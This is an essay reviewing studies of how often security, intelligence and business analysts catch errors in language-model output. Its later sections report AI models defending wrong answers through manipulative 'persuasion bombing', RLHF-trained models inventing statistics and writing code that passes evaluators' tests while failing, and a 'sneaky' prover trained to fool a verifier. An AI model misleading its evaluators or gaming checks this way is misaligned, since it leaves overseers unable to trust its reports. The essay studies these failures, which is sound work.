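Analysts made some of these changes using knowledge the model lacked. Fifteen of the 26 "uncertain" tickets that they closed as benign involved an alert that fires when a device connects through a public tunnelling service. That might be suspicious in a bank, but at a university it usually means a student is running a project. The assistant labelled seven tickets "malicious" that analysts labelled "benign", and the researchers consider only one of these a clear mistake by the assistant. It had treated malware mentioned in an alert's reference notes as if it were on the machine. The other six could have been given either label.

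Banstola and colleagues take the analysts' edits as a sign that the analysts did not trust the assistant too much. The edits show that analysts resist false alarms, but not whether they catch attacks the assistant misses, because nobody independently established which tickets were malicious. All 38 "benign" verdicts may have been right, since most alerts in such centers are harmless. If they had been wrong as often as the "not malicious" verdicts in Microsoft's queues, about two attacks would have gone through without any analyst objecting.

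The analysts also chose which tickets to give the assistant, and their managers let only people with at least six months' experience use it. One analyst did catch an invented detail, a suspicious web address that was in neither the alert nor any of the assistant's searches. The analyst discovered the error only by asking where the address had come from.

### What practitioners fear

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 security practitioners from 17 organizations, including analysts, engineers and managers. The practitioners rated over-reliance the highest of five risks of using language models, mainly because a wrongly dismissed alert could let an attacker in. The head of security at one large firm described the change as going from chasing false alarms to missing real attacks.

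Their explanations include time pressure, exhaustion, inexperience and the persuasiveness of a well-written wrong answer. One manager described how checking might fade as people find that the model works in daily life and then at work, skip a review one day because skipping is easier, and later skip it again. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check a model's output.

These are opinions, and the researchers had put over-reliance on the list themselves. The interviews cannot show how often anyone accepts a wrong verdict. The phishing trial gives some reason to doubt the concern about inexperience. Bono found that analysts with less than a year in the job caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than others, perhaps because junior staff do more of this kind of work. That result is not limited to emails with a false verdict, so inexperienced analysts may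 still defer too much when the agent is wrong.

Most of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted models to err toward false alarms and leave the final check to people. That would suit the analysts at the university, who dismissed alarms they disagreed with but never questioned an all-clear. But more false alarms would also bring back the problem that made these tools attractive. The manager who described the fading checks also complained that a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft, because a large encrypted transfer at night looks like theft. After enough of these false alarms, an analyst may dismiss an alert about a real theft.

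Many also wanted the model to show its reasons and sources so they could check them. Others objected that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer.

### An experiment on explanations in security tools

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining a security tool's recommendations. Rajhans, an engineering manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recruited 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant sorted 16 simulated alerts, four for each style of explanation, into real threats, benign anomalies and false positives.

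| Explanation | Correct decisions | Changed their first judgment | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 12% | 37.5 |
| Short written reasons | 71% | 18% | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 19% | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with optional reasons | 82% | 23% | 49.6 |

The differences in accuracy were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but 24 people judging four alerts per style is a small sample for ranking the styles. Rajhans also reports that novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, while experienced analysts were warier of them.

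These results don't show how often people rejected wrong recommendations, because the figures for accuracy and changes of mind both combine alerts where the tool was right with alerts where it was wrong. The study also had no group without explanations. The paper measures what it calls "trust calibration" with a questionnaire about trust, which doesn't measure reliance.

### Errors inside a written report

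In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) studied how 18 security analysts at Google dealt with model-written summaries of 50 real incidents. Two-thirds of the analysts had more than ten years' experience. The incidents dated from 2022 and 2023, and each had a summary that a colleague had written at the time. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to generate a new summary of each incident from the investigation records, and they planted no errors.

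In the first experiment, 15 analysts read an incident's records, compared the two summaries without being told which was which, and explained which was better. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They pointed out something false or imprecise in the model's summary in 42% of comparisons, and an important omission in 35%. They cited factual errors in the human summaries only nine times.

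Some of the errors would have mattered to a lawyer or an auditor. One summary implied that malware had been blocked before it could run, when its first stage had run. Another said that a project's owner was working to improve security, which nothing in the records supported. One analyst complained that a summary seemed to be full of hallucinations, the usual word for things a model makes up, but a human had written that summary.

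Next, analysts edited 75 of the model's summaries until they considered them complete and correct. They reported fixing at least one factual error in 44 (59%). The typical edit changed 27% of the text, and analysts left a quarter of the summaries almost unchanged. Editing took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 for writing from scratch, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.208).

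So experienced analysts with the records in front of them find many errors when asked to look. But Kramer and colleagues did not count the errors left in the edited summaries, so we can't calculate the share of errors rejected. They also asked analysts for a factually correct summary, and then asked how much factual correction it had needed. An analyst closing a real ticket may not get these reminders.

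In the final experiment, two other analysts compared the edited summaries with the originals and preferred the edited ones in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%). This shows that the edited summaries were useful, but not that they were free of the model's errors, because a reader can prefer a longer and better organized summary that still contains a false statement. The edited summaries had a median length of 345 characters, compared with 264 for the originals. The originals may also have been written in a hurry during an incident. A fairer comparison would have used the summaries that the same analysts wrote from scratch during the experiment.

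Of the 13 analysts who completed a survey, seven preferred editing the drafts and five preferred writing alone. The main complaint was the effort of checking facts. One analyst's reason for writing the summary personally was that it made the analyst check that the investigation had answered its original questions and left no lead unexplored. An analyst who only edits may correct every sentence in the draft and still not notice that the investigation missed a lead.

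### Intelligence analysts

No public experiment appears to have measured how often intelligence analysts reject wrong text from a language model. The available studies test whether a model helps with intelligence work or whether analysts can recognize fake images.

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) tested deepCOM, a German tool that answers questions from a collection of documents, names its sources and summarizes each document. It also labels the people, places, dates and organizations in a text. The results came from 29 soldiers, mostly in their twenties, who were recruited through a master's course in intelligence and were not a sample of experienced analysts. One of the researchers worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

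Participants had 30 minutes and 50 news articles to brief a commander on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. The articles contradicted one another. Western governments said that the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said that a conventional bomb had hit a rebel store of the gas. Only about a third of the articles were directly useful. Fourteen participants had deepCOM's AI functions, and 15 had an ordinary keyword search. The answer key came from seven experienced military analysts, who did the same task without a time limit and took almost four hours on average.

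The group with AI scored 18.2 points on average, and the group without it scored 11.5 (p = 0.007). The AI group's probability estimates for various claims were also closer to the experts' (p = 0.047). The benefit was clearest for questions with short factual answers, such as how many people had been injured. The two groups did not differ significantly on questions that required an argument.

The score measures agreement with the experts, not whether participants rejected deepCOM's wrong answers, so a participant could have reached 18 points while accepting several of them. Nitzl and colleagues mention one case of rejection in passing. Three participants had planned to use the automatic labels to find relevant articles, but they rejected the whole function, including its correct labels, after seeing errors such as people labelled as places. Those errors were obvious, but a false sentence in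 a summary may not be.

A small change would let the experiment measure correct rejection. The researchers could alter a few of deepCOM's summaries to contradict the articles, for example by attributing the Russian account to the French government, and then count how many of the false claims appeared in the briefings. Participants already had to name a source for every answer, so the researchers could also check whether the cited article contradicted the answer.

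IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, has funded a programme called REASON to develop software that comments on an analyst's draft report by suggesting further evidence and pointing out weaknesses in the reasoning. Some comments will be wrong, and an analyst who follows a wrong one may make a sound report worse. Teams separate from the developers test IARPA's programmes, but results on how often analysts reject REASON's wrong comments do not appear to be public.

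The best measurements of working intelligence analysts come from a study of images, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026). Its 32 participants, all analysts employed by the US government, viewed a mix of 40 photographs and AI-generated pictures, received 30 minutes of training, and then viewed 40 more. Half saw one set before the training and the other after it, and the rest saw them in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between the sets could not be mistaken for an effect of training.

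Before the training, the analysts were right 72% of the time. Members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger collection that the images came from. The comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that intelligence work had made people better at spotting fakes. Analysts without experience in digital forensics scored 63%, and those with some experience scored about 74%.

Training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). The trainers taught analysts to look for signs such as malformed hands, waxy skin, garbled lettering and impossible shadows. They also included real photographs with flaws, to show that a flaw does not prove a picture fake. This may be why most of the gain came from real photographs, which analysts had too often called fake. Sensitivity, the ability to tell real from fake, rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while the criterion, or decision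 threshold, changed little (−0.12, p = 0.230). Seeing the phishing agent's verdicts had instead coincided with a large change in threshold and little change in the ability to tell right from wrong.

The image results are a poor guide to whether half an hour of training would help analysts judge model-written text. Accuracy rose by about 40 points on portraits but did not improve significantly on any other kind of picture. The analysts also took the second test immediately after the lesson, so the study does not show how long the benefit lasts. And they had to decide whether a machine had made each picture, whereas an analyst reading a model's summary already knows that a machine wrote it and has to work out which sentences are false.

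## Do data and business analysts catch errors in generated analyses?

Business and data analysts catch some of the errors in analyses that a language model generates, but they miss many, even when they know errors are likely. A generated analysis is harder to judge than a single answer because every step can work as written even if the method doesn't answer the question.

Suppose a television maker asks a model how far sales would rise above average if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The model writes a program that predicts sales at $1,000, compares them with an average week and reports a rise of 5%. The program runs without an error message, and 5% is correct for that price. But sales would have risen 20% at $850, which the program never tested. Rechecking the arithmetic would not expose this mistake, so the reader has to compare the program with the question and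 notice that it tested only one price in the range.

The numbers here are made up, but *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) describes a model that made this mistake. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, in which an AI assistant inverted the calculation when working out percentages of shows by language and genre. The percentages still added up to 100, but across the wrong categories. One analyst said that seeing percentages add up to 100 would be enough to give them confidence at a glance.

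### Reading the procedure and looking at the data

In an early study of how analysts check generated analyses, Gu and colleagues watched 22 people judge the output of Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that answers questions about a dataset by writing and running code. The participants all analysed data at a large software company and included program managers, engineers and a finance manager.

The study used naturally occurring errors. The researchers put 660 questions to GPT-4, took 50 that it answered wrongly, and found that Code Interpreter also got 22 of those wrong. They chose most of their tasks from those 22 and included two analyses without errors. They told each analyst that an intern had used the AI and was unsure of the result. The analysts could read the AI's explanation and code, and could sort and filter the data at each stage, but they could not ask the AI follow-up questions.

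In 41 of 52 checks, the analysts began by trying to understand the procedure the AI had followed. Once they suspected a problem, they more often turned to the data and asked whether the numbers made sense. One realised that a list of the top-rated Nivea products left out a separate brand called Nivea Men, and filtered the original table to investigate. Another thought 2,800 incoming flights was a lot for one day and went back to the procedure, in which the AI had counted bookings instead of flights.

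Moving between procedure and data helps only if the analyst has some independent idea of the right answer. In one task, analysts had to find how many items bought in November had been returned to the seller. The AI counted every unit returned, but the correct answer was the number of different products. One analyst went through the original data by hand, but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like. This check repeated the AI's misreading of the question, so the result matched and the analyst declared it correct.

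Gu and colleagues do not report how many errors the analysts caught, but their record of each session allows a rough count. Analysts noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 checks of flawed analyses (72%) and in six of the 13 checks of sound ones (46%). The record does not show whether they then rejected the analysis, or whether the problem they noticed was the real one, so the share of correct rejections was probably below 72%. The conditions also favoured the analysts, because their only time limit was the length of the session and they had just completed a practice task with an error in it.

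### Marketing professionals who knew there were flaws

Virk and Liu tested ten professionals who could not have written the analyses themselves. They worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least monthly, but had never worked in programming or data science. Each judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictitious television company. Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, had produced the analyses. Participants saw a plain-language description of the method and results, but not the code.

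The researchers tried hard to make participants suspicious of the AI. A highlighted note with every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words and then list its shortcomings. They earned $8, and the top three performers received another $6.

Even so, participants caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision. When the model's explanation of sudden sales peaks left out holidays, most of these marketing professionals did not object. When the model searched for the best marketing plan, it kept each activity within the range the company had tried before. Nobody pointed out that this excluded spending more on advertising than ever before, which is an ordinary idea in marketing.

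Some results were also hard to judge in the form the model gave them. It chose between two ways of predicting sales by their mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual sales, and reported about 133,936,095 for the better one. The square root, about 11,600, is roughly how far a typical prediction missed, in the same units as sales. A manager could have compared 11,600 with a normal week's sales to decide whether the predictions were useful, but few people could do that with the squared figure. One marketing associate approved of the method because comparing two models seemed productive. A chief marketing officer complained that readers were "just supposed to trust the results".

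Virk and Liu suspected that people overlooked the AI's decisions because they were hidden in paragraphs, or because people could not think of alternatives. They recruited 18 more professionals and showed each one four analyses laid out in separate steps, and four that also listed two alternatives for each decision. The pricing task produced the largest difference.

| Presentation of the pricing analysis | Noticed that the AI had tested only one price |
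|---|---|
| Paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Separate steps probably help here because a reader can easily compare "test the price at $1,000" with the range in the question once it has its own line. The alternatives may have made that step harder to notice again, because they were mostly technical and gave people more to read. Two participants said the alternatives focused too much on method.

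The groups are so small, though, that chance could explain both differences. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives p = 0.14 for separate steps versus paragraphs and p = 0.13 for separate steps with versus without alternatives. The pricing flaw was also the only one that the new layout made much easier to find. On four of the other seven tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, although the alternatives had little to do with those flaws. Virk and Liu suggest that reading alternatives may have made people think harder.

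All eight analyses contained at least one flaw, so someone who objected to everything would have done well, and the surveys cannot show whether participants could tell a bad analysis from a good one. Some objections were mistaken, such as one manager's complaint that the model should have kept more data for testing than for training, when the usual practice is the reverse. Participants also listed shortcomings without having to decide whether to use the analysis, and a manager might list a flaw and follow the recommendation anyway.

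Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, so the surveys are better evidence of what business readers overlook than of how often a current model would mislead them.

### Consultants and a model that argues back

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on business professionals. In it, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, did realistic consulting tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without it. When the tasks were within the model's ability, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of them, worked about 25% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's ability, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants without it.

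Those 19 points correspond to over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' narrower sense, which is the harm that AI adds. They don't show what share of wrong answers consultants rejected, because that would require knowing which answer GPT-4 gave each person. The researchers call the limit of the model's ability "jagged" because AI can improve performance on one task and harm it on another that seems equally difficult. A consultant who has just had good help from the model therefore has little warning when the next task is one where it does harm.

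GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might well solve the task it failed. The experiment is still useful as an early demonstration that professionals can do worse at their own work when they use AI.

A follow-up study examined how GPT-4 responded when consultants questioned its answers. Ferrazzi and Smith's *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them* reports that the model argued harder for its earlier answer when consultants checked its facts, pointed out flaws or disagreed. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model appealed to logic, trust and emotion, and sometimes gave the consultant large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested. Ferrazzi and Smith mention 72 consultants in the study, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives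 244. The smaller number may refer to a subset.

Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that these results compromise the whole idea of relying on a human to oversee the model. The published summaries don't support a claim that strong, because they describe how the model responded but not how many consultants gave in, or whether those who gave in had been right. Downes, a critic of the study, also points out that it used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and doubts that the business problem had a single correct answer. If it didn't, a model that defends its recommendation may be acting as a competent colleague would.

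In the smaller experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-3.5 sometimes abandoned a wrong answer when questioned. Asking a model to defend its analysis still seems a poor way to check it, because the model can produce a persuasive defence whether the analysis is right or wrong. Testing another price in the television company's data would be a better check than arguing about the first one.

### Stock analysts' published reports

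*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) examines whether an AI platform changed the reports on American companies written by financial analysts, who forecast company earnings for investors. It covers months of ordinary use, which laboratory tasks cannot do. In December 2023 the data provider FactSet added Mercury, an AI platform that answers questions in plain language and draws charts, at no extra cost to subscribers. Xue and colleagues compared how reports that cited FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed over the same period. Their sample was 46,853 pairings of a report with a company it covered, dated from January 2022 to October 2024.

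The FactSet reports became richer, with 26% more distinct sources, 24% broader topic coverage and 21% more methods of analysis, and they came out sooner after earnings announcements. But the earnings forecasts in them became relatively less accurate. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered more complex sets of companies, worked in smaller teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day.

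Xue and colleagues conclude that Mercury gave the busiest analysts more information than they could process. To test this, they trained a statistical model to forecast earnings from the signals in the reports, company financial data and other analysts' recent forecasts. Its accuracy did not fall for the FactSet reports, which suggests that the information had not become worse. The test is not decisive, because the financial data and other analysts' forecasts could have kept the statistical model accurate even if some of Mercury's information was wrong.

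The study cannot show whether analysts rejected wrong outputs. Xue and colleagues could see whether a report cited FactSet, but not whether its author had used Mercury, what it had produced or whether that output was correct. A bad forecast may come from accepting a false figure or from weighing true but conflicting figures badly. After the launch, the proportion of reports citing FactSet rose from about a quarter to nearly half, and small brokerages increased their use the most. The reports before and after therefore came from somewhat different analysts. The researchers adjusted for many such differences and found no similar changes at three competing data providers, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes.

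The study adds evidence from real work that more material and faster publication can coincide with worse judgement when analysts are busy. Participants in most experiments have one task at a time and never face that pressure.

### Why errors go unchecked

To reject an error for good reason, an analyst must doubt the output, check it successfully and act on the result. Blanchard and colleagues call these stages scepticism, verification and reliance, and found that nearly all studies measure reliance but few directly measure scepticism or verification. Researchers therefore often cannot tell whether someone who accepted a wrong analysis never doubted it or checked it and missed the error.

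For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. The respondents were members of the public describing their own habits, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

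Their reasons for not checking were mostly sensible. Some used AI only for things that did not matter, and others said checking cancelled out the time AI saved. A few had checked at first and stopped once the answers proved reliable, much as a security manager interviewed by Thurner and colleagues had feared.

About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit lets through any error that looks normal. The arithmetic is simple:

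share of errors caught = share that look suspicious × share of those that a check exposes

If a person checks only the 40% of errors that look suspicious, and checking exposes 90% of those, they catch 36% of all errors. Perfect checking would raise that only to 40%. Someone who finds a 5% rise plausible wouldn't check the pricing analysis, so they would miss its error.

Watching people work reveals more than surveying them. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 academic researchers, mostly doctoral students, for half an hour each as they used a language model for a task from their own research. The participants did not know beforehand that the study was about checking.

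Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other work. This saves effort if most of the material never gets used, but the researchers warn that people may never get around to checking. By the time they do, they may also have built other ideas on the unchecked claim. An analyst under a deadline may have no later chance to check.

One successful check could also replace several others. One participant, who had previously received inaccurate quotations from the model, looked up a quotation in the source paper and found it more or less right. The participant then accepted two further quotations and an earlier one without looking them up.

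The form of an answer could also discourage doubt. Models often began by restating the question, which made participants expect that the rest would address it. Models also cited papers that had relevant titles but did not support the claim. A data analysis could easily mislead in the same way, since a response that begins "To find the best price between $800 and $1,200" sounds as if it will test the whole range.

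Some participants noticed mistakes and accepted them anyway. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of an AI model but decided that it made no difference to the task. This is over-reliance by a strict count, but correcting the detail would have achieved nothing. Studies that count every accepted error equally will overstate the harm if the errors people accept are mostly trivial.

### Does expertise help?

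Knowledge of a subject helps most when the output contradicts it. Visani Scozzi and colleagues saw researchers go back to the source when a model credited a paper with a claim that did not match what they remembered. Researchers new to a topic often checked nothing. One saw an unfamiliar term and concluded, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful".

The marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's surveys knew about holidays but still did not notice that the analysis of peak sales left them out. Omissions may be harder to catch than false statements because they don't contradict anything the reader knows. Virk and Liu's participants did flag faulty logic more often than missing elements. Familiarity can also reduce checking. Some of the academic researchers accepted answers because they recognised the authors and concepts in them.

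Technical skill has an equally uncertain effect. Virk and Liu's participants lacked training, yet most of the flaws they found were technical. In the study by Gu and colleagues, an analyst who had never used Python, the language of the AI's code, worked out the steps in a database language and compared them with the AI's. Others who could not follow the code were less confident in their conclusions. But of the two analysts whom Gu and colleagues single out for reaching wrong conclusions, one was a software engineer with 15 years' experience who was very comfortable with code. The other, who misjudged the November returns, was used to datasets with hundreds of thousands of rows.

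Experience may make analysts more suspicious without making them much better at telling good analyses from bad. Five of Gu and colleagues' analysts, who were used to looking for problems in data, began by making a plan and deciding what to expect. According to the session records, they noticed a possible problem in six of seven flawed analyses, compared with 22 of 32 for everyone else. But they also noticed a possible problem in four of five sound analyses, compared with two of eight for everyone else. These numbers are tiny, and investigating a doubt before dismissing it is good practice, though it takes time that the busiest stock analysts did not have.

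## Does an improved model make its errors easier to reject?

Analysts miss many errors despite expertise and warnings, so a company may retrain the model or give it new instructions instead of relying on analysts to catch its mistakes. To test whether the change helped, researchers have people judge outputs from both the off-the-shelf model and the changed one, preferably without telling them which is which.

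The accepted-error rate, the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted, combines how often the model is wrong with how often people accept its errors:

accepted-error rate = P(wrong) × P(accepted given wrong)

Suppose the security company's current model gets 20% of its verdicts wrong and analysts accept half of those errors. The accepted-error rate is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10% of all verdicts. A retrained model gets only 10% wrong, but analysts accept 80% of its errors, so the accepted-error rate is 8%. The retrained model does less harm, although analysts reject a smaller share of its errors.

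People cannot accept more than 100% of a model's errors, so a large enough cut in errors always reduces the number they accept. If people reject a fifth of a model's errors, as Shaw and Nave's participants roughly did, a replacement that makes a quarter fewer errors will lead them to accept fewer, even if they reject none. The phishing analysts rejected 54% of the false all-clears, so a replacement would have to make fewer than 46% as many to guarantee an improvement. The better people are at catching errors, the more their acceptance of errors can rise when a new model's errors are more convincing.

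The rate excludes correct outputs that people reject, and it weights all accepted errors equally. If the retrained model's remaining errors are mostly missed thefts and the old model's were mostly false alarms, the retrained model's 8% could be worse than the old model's 10%.

### Two models make different errors

The rise in acceptance from 50% to 80% could come from a change in analysts' judgement or in how persuasive the errors are, but a change in the mix of errors alone could also produce it. Suppose the old model makes 20 errors in 100 verdicts. Ten are crude, and analysts reject eight of them. The other ten are subtle, and analysts reject two. The retrained model corrects all the crude errors and keeps the subtle ones. Analysts still reject two of those ten, so acceptance rises to 80%.

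Now suppose the retrained model corrects five errors of each kind and explains the other ten so well that analysts reject only two. The totals are the same, but this time retraining did make errors harder to reject. Researchers who compare only the two acceptance rates cannot tell these cases apart. This is a selection problem because the two models get different sets of questions wrong, and the better model's remaining errors may be on harder questions.

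One remedy is to compare people's judgements only on questions that both models get wrong. In the first case, analysts reject two of the ten shared errors from each model, so the difference disappears. In the second, they reject five of the ten from the old model and two from the new one. But this comparison excludes the errors that the new model corrected and any it introduced. If the new model is much better, few shared errors remain, and those are probably unusual. The two models can also be wrong in different ways on the same question, for instance when one model's program fails every test and the other's fails only in a rare case.

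The other remedy is to use the accepted-error rate, which counts accepted errors as a share of all questions. A company can use this rate to predict how many errors will get through, provided that the test questions resemble its real work. However, the rate may fall only because the model makes fewer errors, so a lower rate does not show that errors have become easier to reject.

### Training a model on people's approval

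In the best-known experiment on this question, training made a model's errors harder to reject. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common step in making chatbots. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

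Raters are often in a hurry. They overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long, and the reward model learns these preferences too. A language model can then raise its score by sounding right more often, which may be easier than improving its accuracy.

Wen and colleagues tested this with two small models. Meta's Llama 2 answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model built from judgements of this task and once with a reward model built from people's general preferences between chatbot answers. The other model wrote programs. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded this model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

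Other people then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students with Python experience could run their own tests and had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted | Change in approval | Change in accepted-error rate |
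|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points | about +11 points |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points | about +8 points |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points | about +14 points |

The second column of figures uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each row, so harder questions cannot explain the rise. The last column does not appear in the paper but follows from its other results:

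accepted-error rate = (share approved + share misjudged − share correct) / 2

This works because the approved outputs and the misjudged outputs both include the accepted errors. Without those errors, the two groups contain the correct outputs that people approved and the correct outputs that they rejected, which together are all the correct outputs. Training barely changed the model's accuracy, so the table uses a single value for it.

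The same arithmetic shows that the evaluators had become less able to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. If they had only become more willing to approve, they would also have rejected fewer correct outputs. But the share of outputs that were both correct and rejected stayed about the same in two of the settings and rose by about five percentage points in the third. The phishing agent's verdicts, by contrast, had mainly made analysts less willing to object.

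Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes for answers from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes when judging the trained version's output than the earlier version's.

The evaluators' comments help explain why. The model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes nonsense, and once the model switched from defending one answer to defending the other in the same argument. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and one evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some of these programs passed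 every test the evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests for its problem. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models with an accurate reward, given only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. This made the models right more often, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the flawed rewards. On the reading questions, evaluators often chose "unsure" because the model had not been rewarded for explaining itself well. The extra false acceptances under the flawed rewards therefore seem to have come from rewarding outputs that could be convincing but wrong.

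### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their method as standard practice, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on that. Chandna and colleagues inspected the code and found that it kept only a short opening of each passage during training. They estimate that this text was not enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model received none of the passage. A model trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly and can raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

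Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setting with the general reward by giving both models the whole passage, switching to a newer version of Llama that could read longer texts, and having it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result may therefore depend partly on the particular model or its prompts.

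Wen's team told the critics that it had deliberately limited the information, because real evaluators cannot read everything either. This is partly reasonable, since hurried managers do approve reports without opening the sources. But it doesn't explain why the model that wrote the answers also lacked the passage, and the original paper mentions neither restriction. The figures for reading questions are therefore weak evidence about how ordinary training affects people.

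The criticism is also limited because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they cannot say whether people would find the repaired model's remaining errors (28%) harder to reject. If people accepted 47% of errors before training, as Wen's evaluators did, they would still accept fewer wrong answers overall from the repaired model unless they accepted more than about 85% of its errors.

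The programming result has held up better under criticism. The code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions, a less serious flaw, and the critics did not rerun that training. They point out, however, that a tight limit on program length may have rewarded dense code, which is harder for people to check.

They also do not dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that an answer that only looks sourced earns the same approval as one that is sourced until somebody checks. It still calls Wen and colleagues' work the closest earlier result. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In conversations about products for sale, it also led the model to make more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading.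 These results do not show whether people rejected what the model wrote.

Asking for ratings later may reduce the incentive. In an experiment in *RLHS* (2025), people talked to a chatbot, decided whether to buy a product, and rated their satisfaction. They rated it again after learning more, and could then keep or return the product. Users of a chatbot trained on immediate ratings were slightly more satisfied at first, but their satisfaction had fallen sharply by the second rating (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹). Users of a chatbot trained on ratings given in hindsight made purchases that served them better. Like a count of accepted errors over all cases, these outcomes suggest that fewer people acted on bad advice, but not that people became better at spotting it.

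### Training a model to be checkable

Even a perfectly accurate reward can make a model's work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct solutions. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Paid checkers, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged them more slowly and less accurately than solutions from before training. The decline was greatest where checking matters most, on problems the model could not reliably solve.

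As a remedy, the researchers set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. They wanted the verifier to accept the prover's correct solutions and reject any wrong ones, which is appropriate reliance with a small model in place of a person. Each round of training had two steps.

1. The verifier studied equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and learned to score how likely a solution was to be correct.
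2. The prover received instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earned a higher reward the more convincing its correct solutions were to the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned more for convincing solutions that were wrong. Any solution that the verifier found less convincing than average earned a penalty.

In the next round, the verifier then trained on the prover's new solutions, including the sneaky ones. As the verifier learned to catch subtler mistakes, the helpful prover had to write solutions that would still pass this stricter check.

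Human checkers also found the helpful solutions easier to judge as the rounds went on. By the end, the checkers judged them about as accurately as solutions from the untrained model. The helpful solutions were correct much more often than the untrained model's, but less often than those from the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

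So legibility training kept solutions as easy to check as at the start, but no easier. Because the model also made fewer errors, the accepted-error rate probably fell. The main results don't confirm this because they include only checkers' overall accuracy, which can rise even if checkers reject no more of the wrong solutions.

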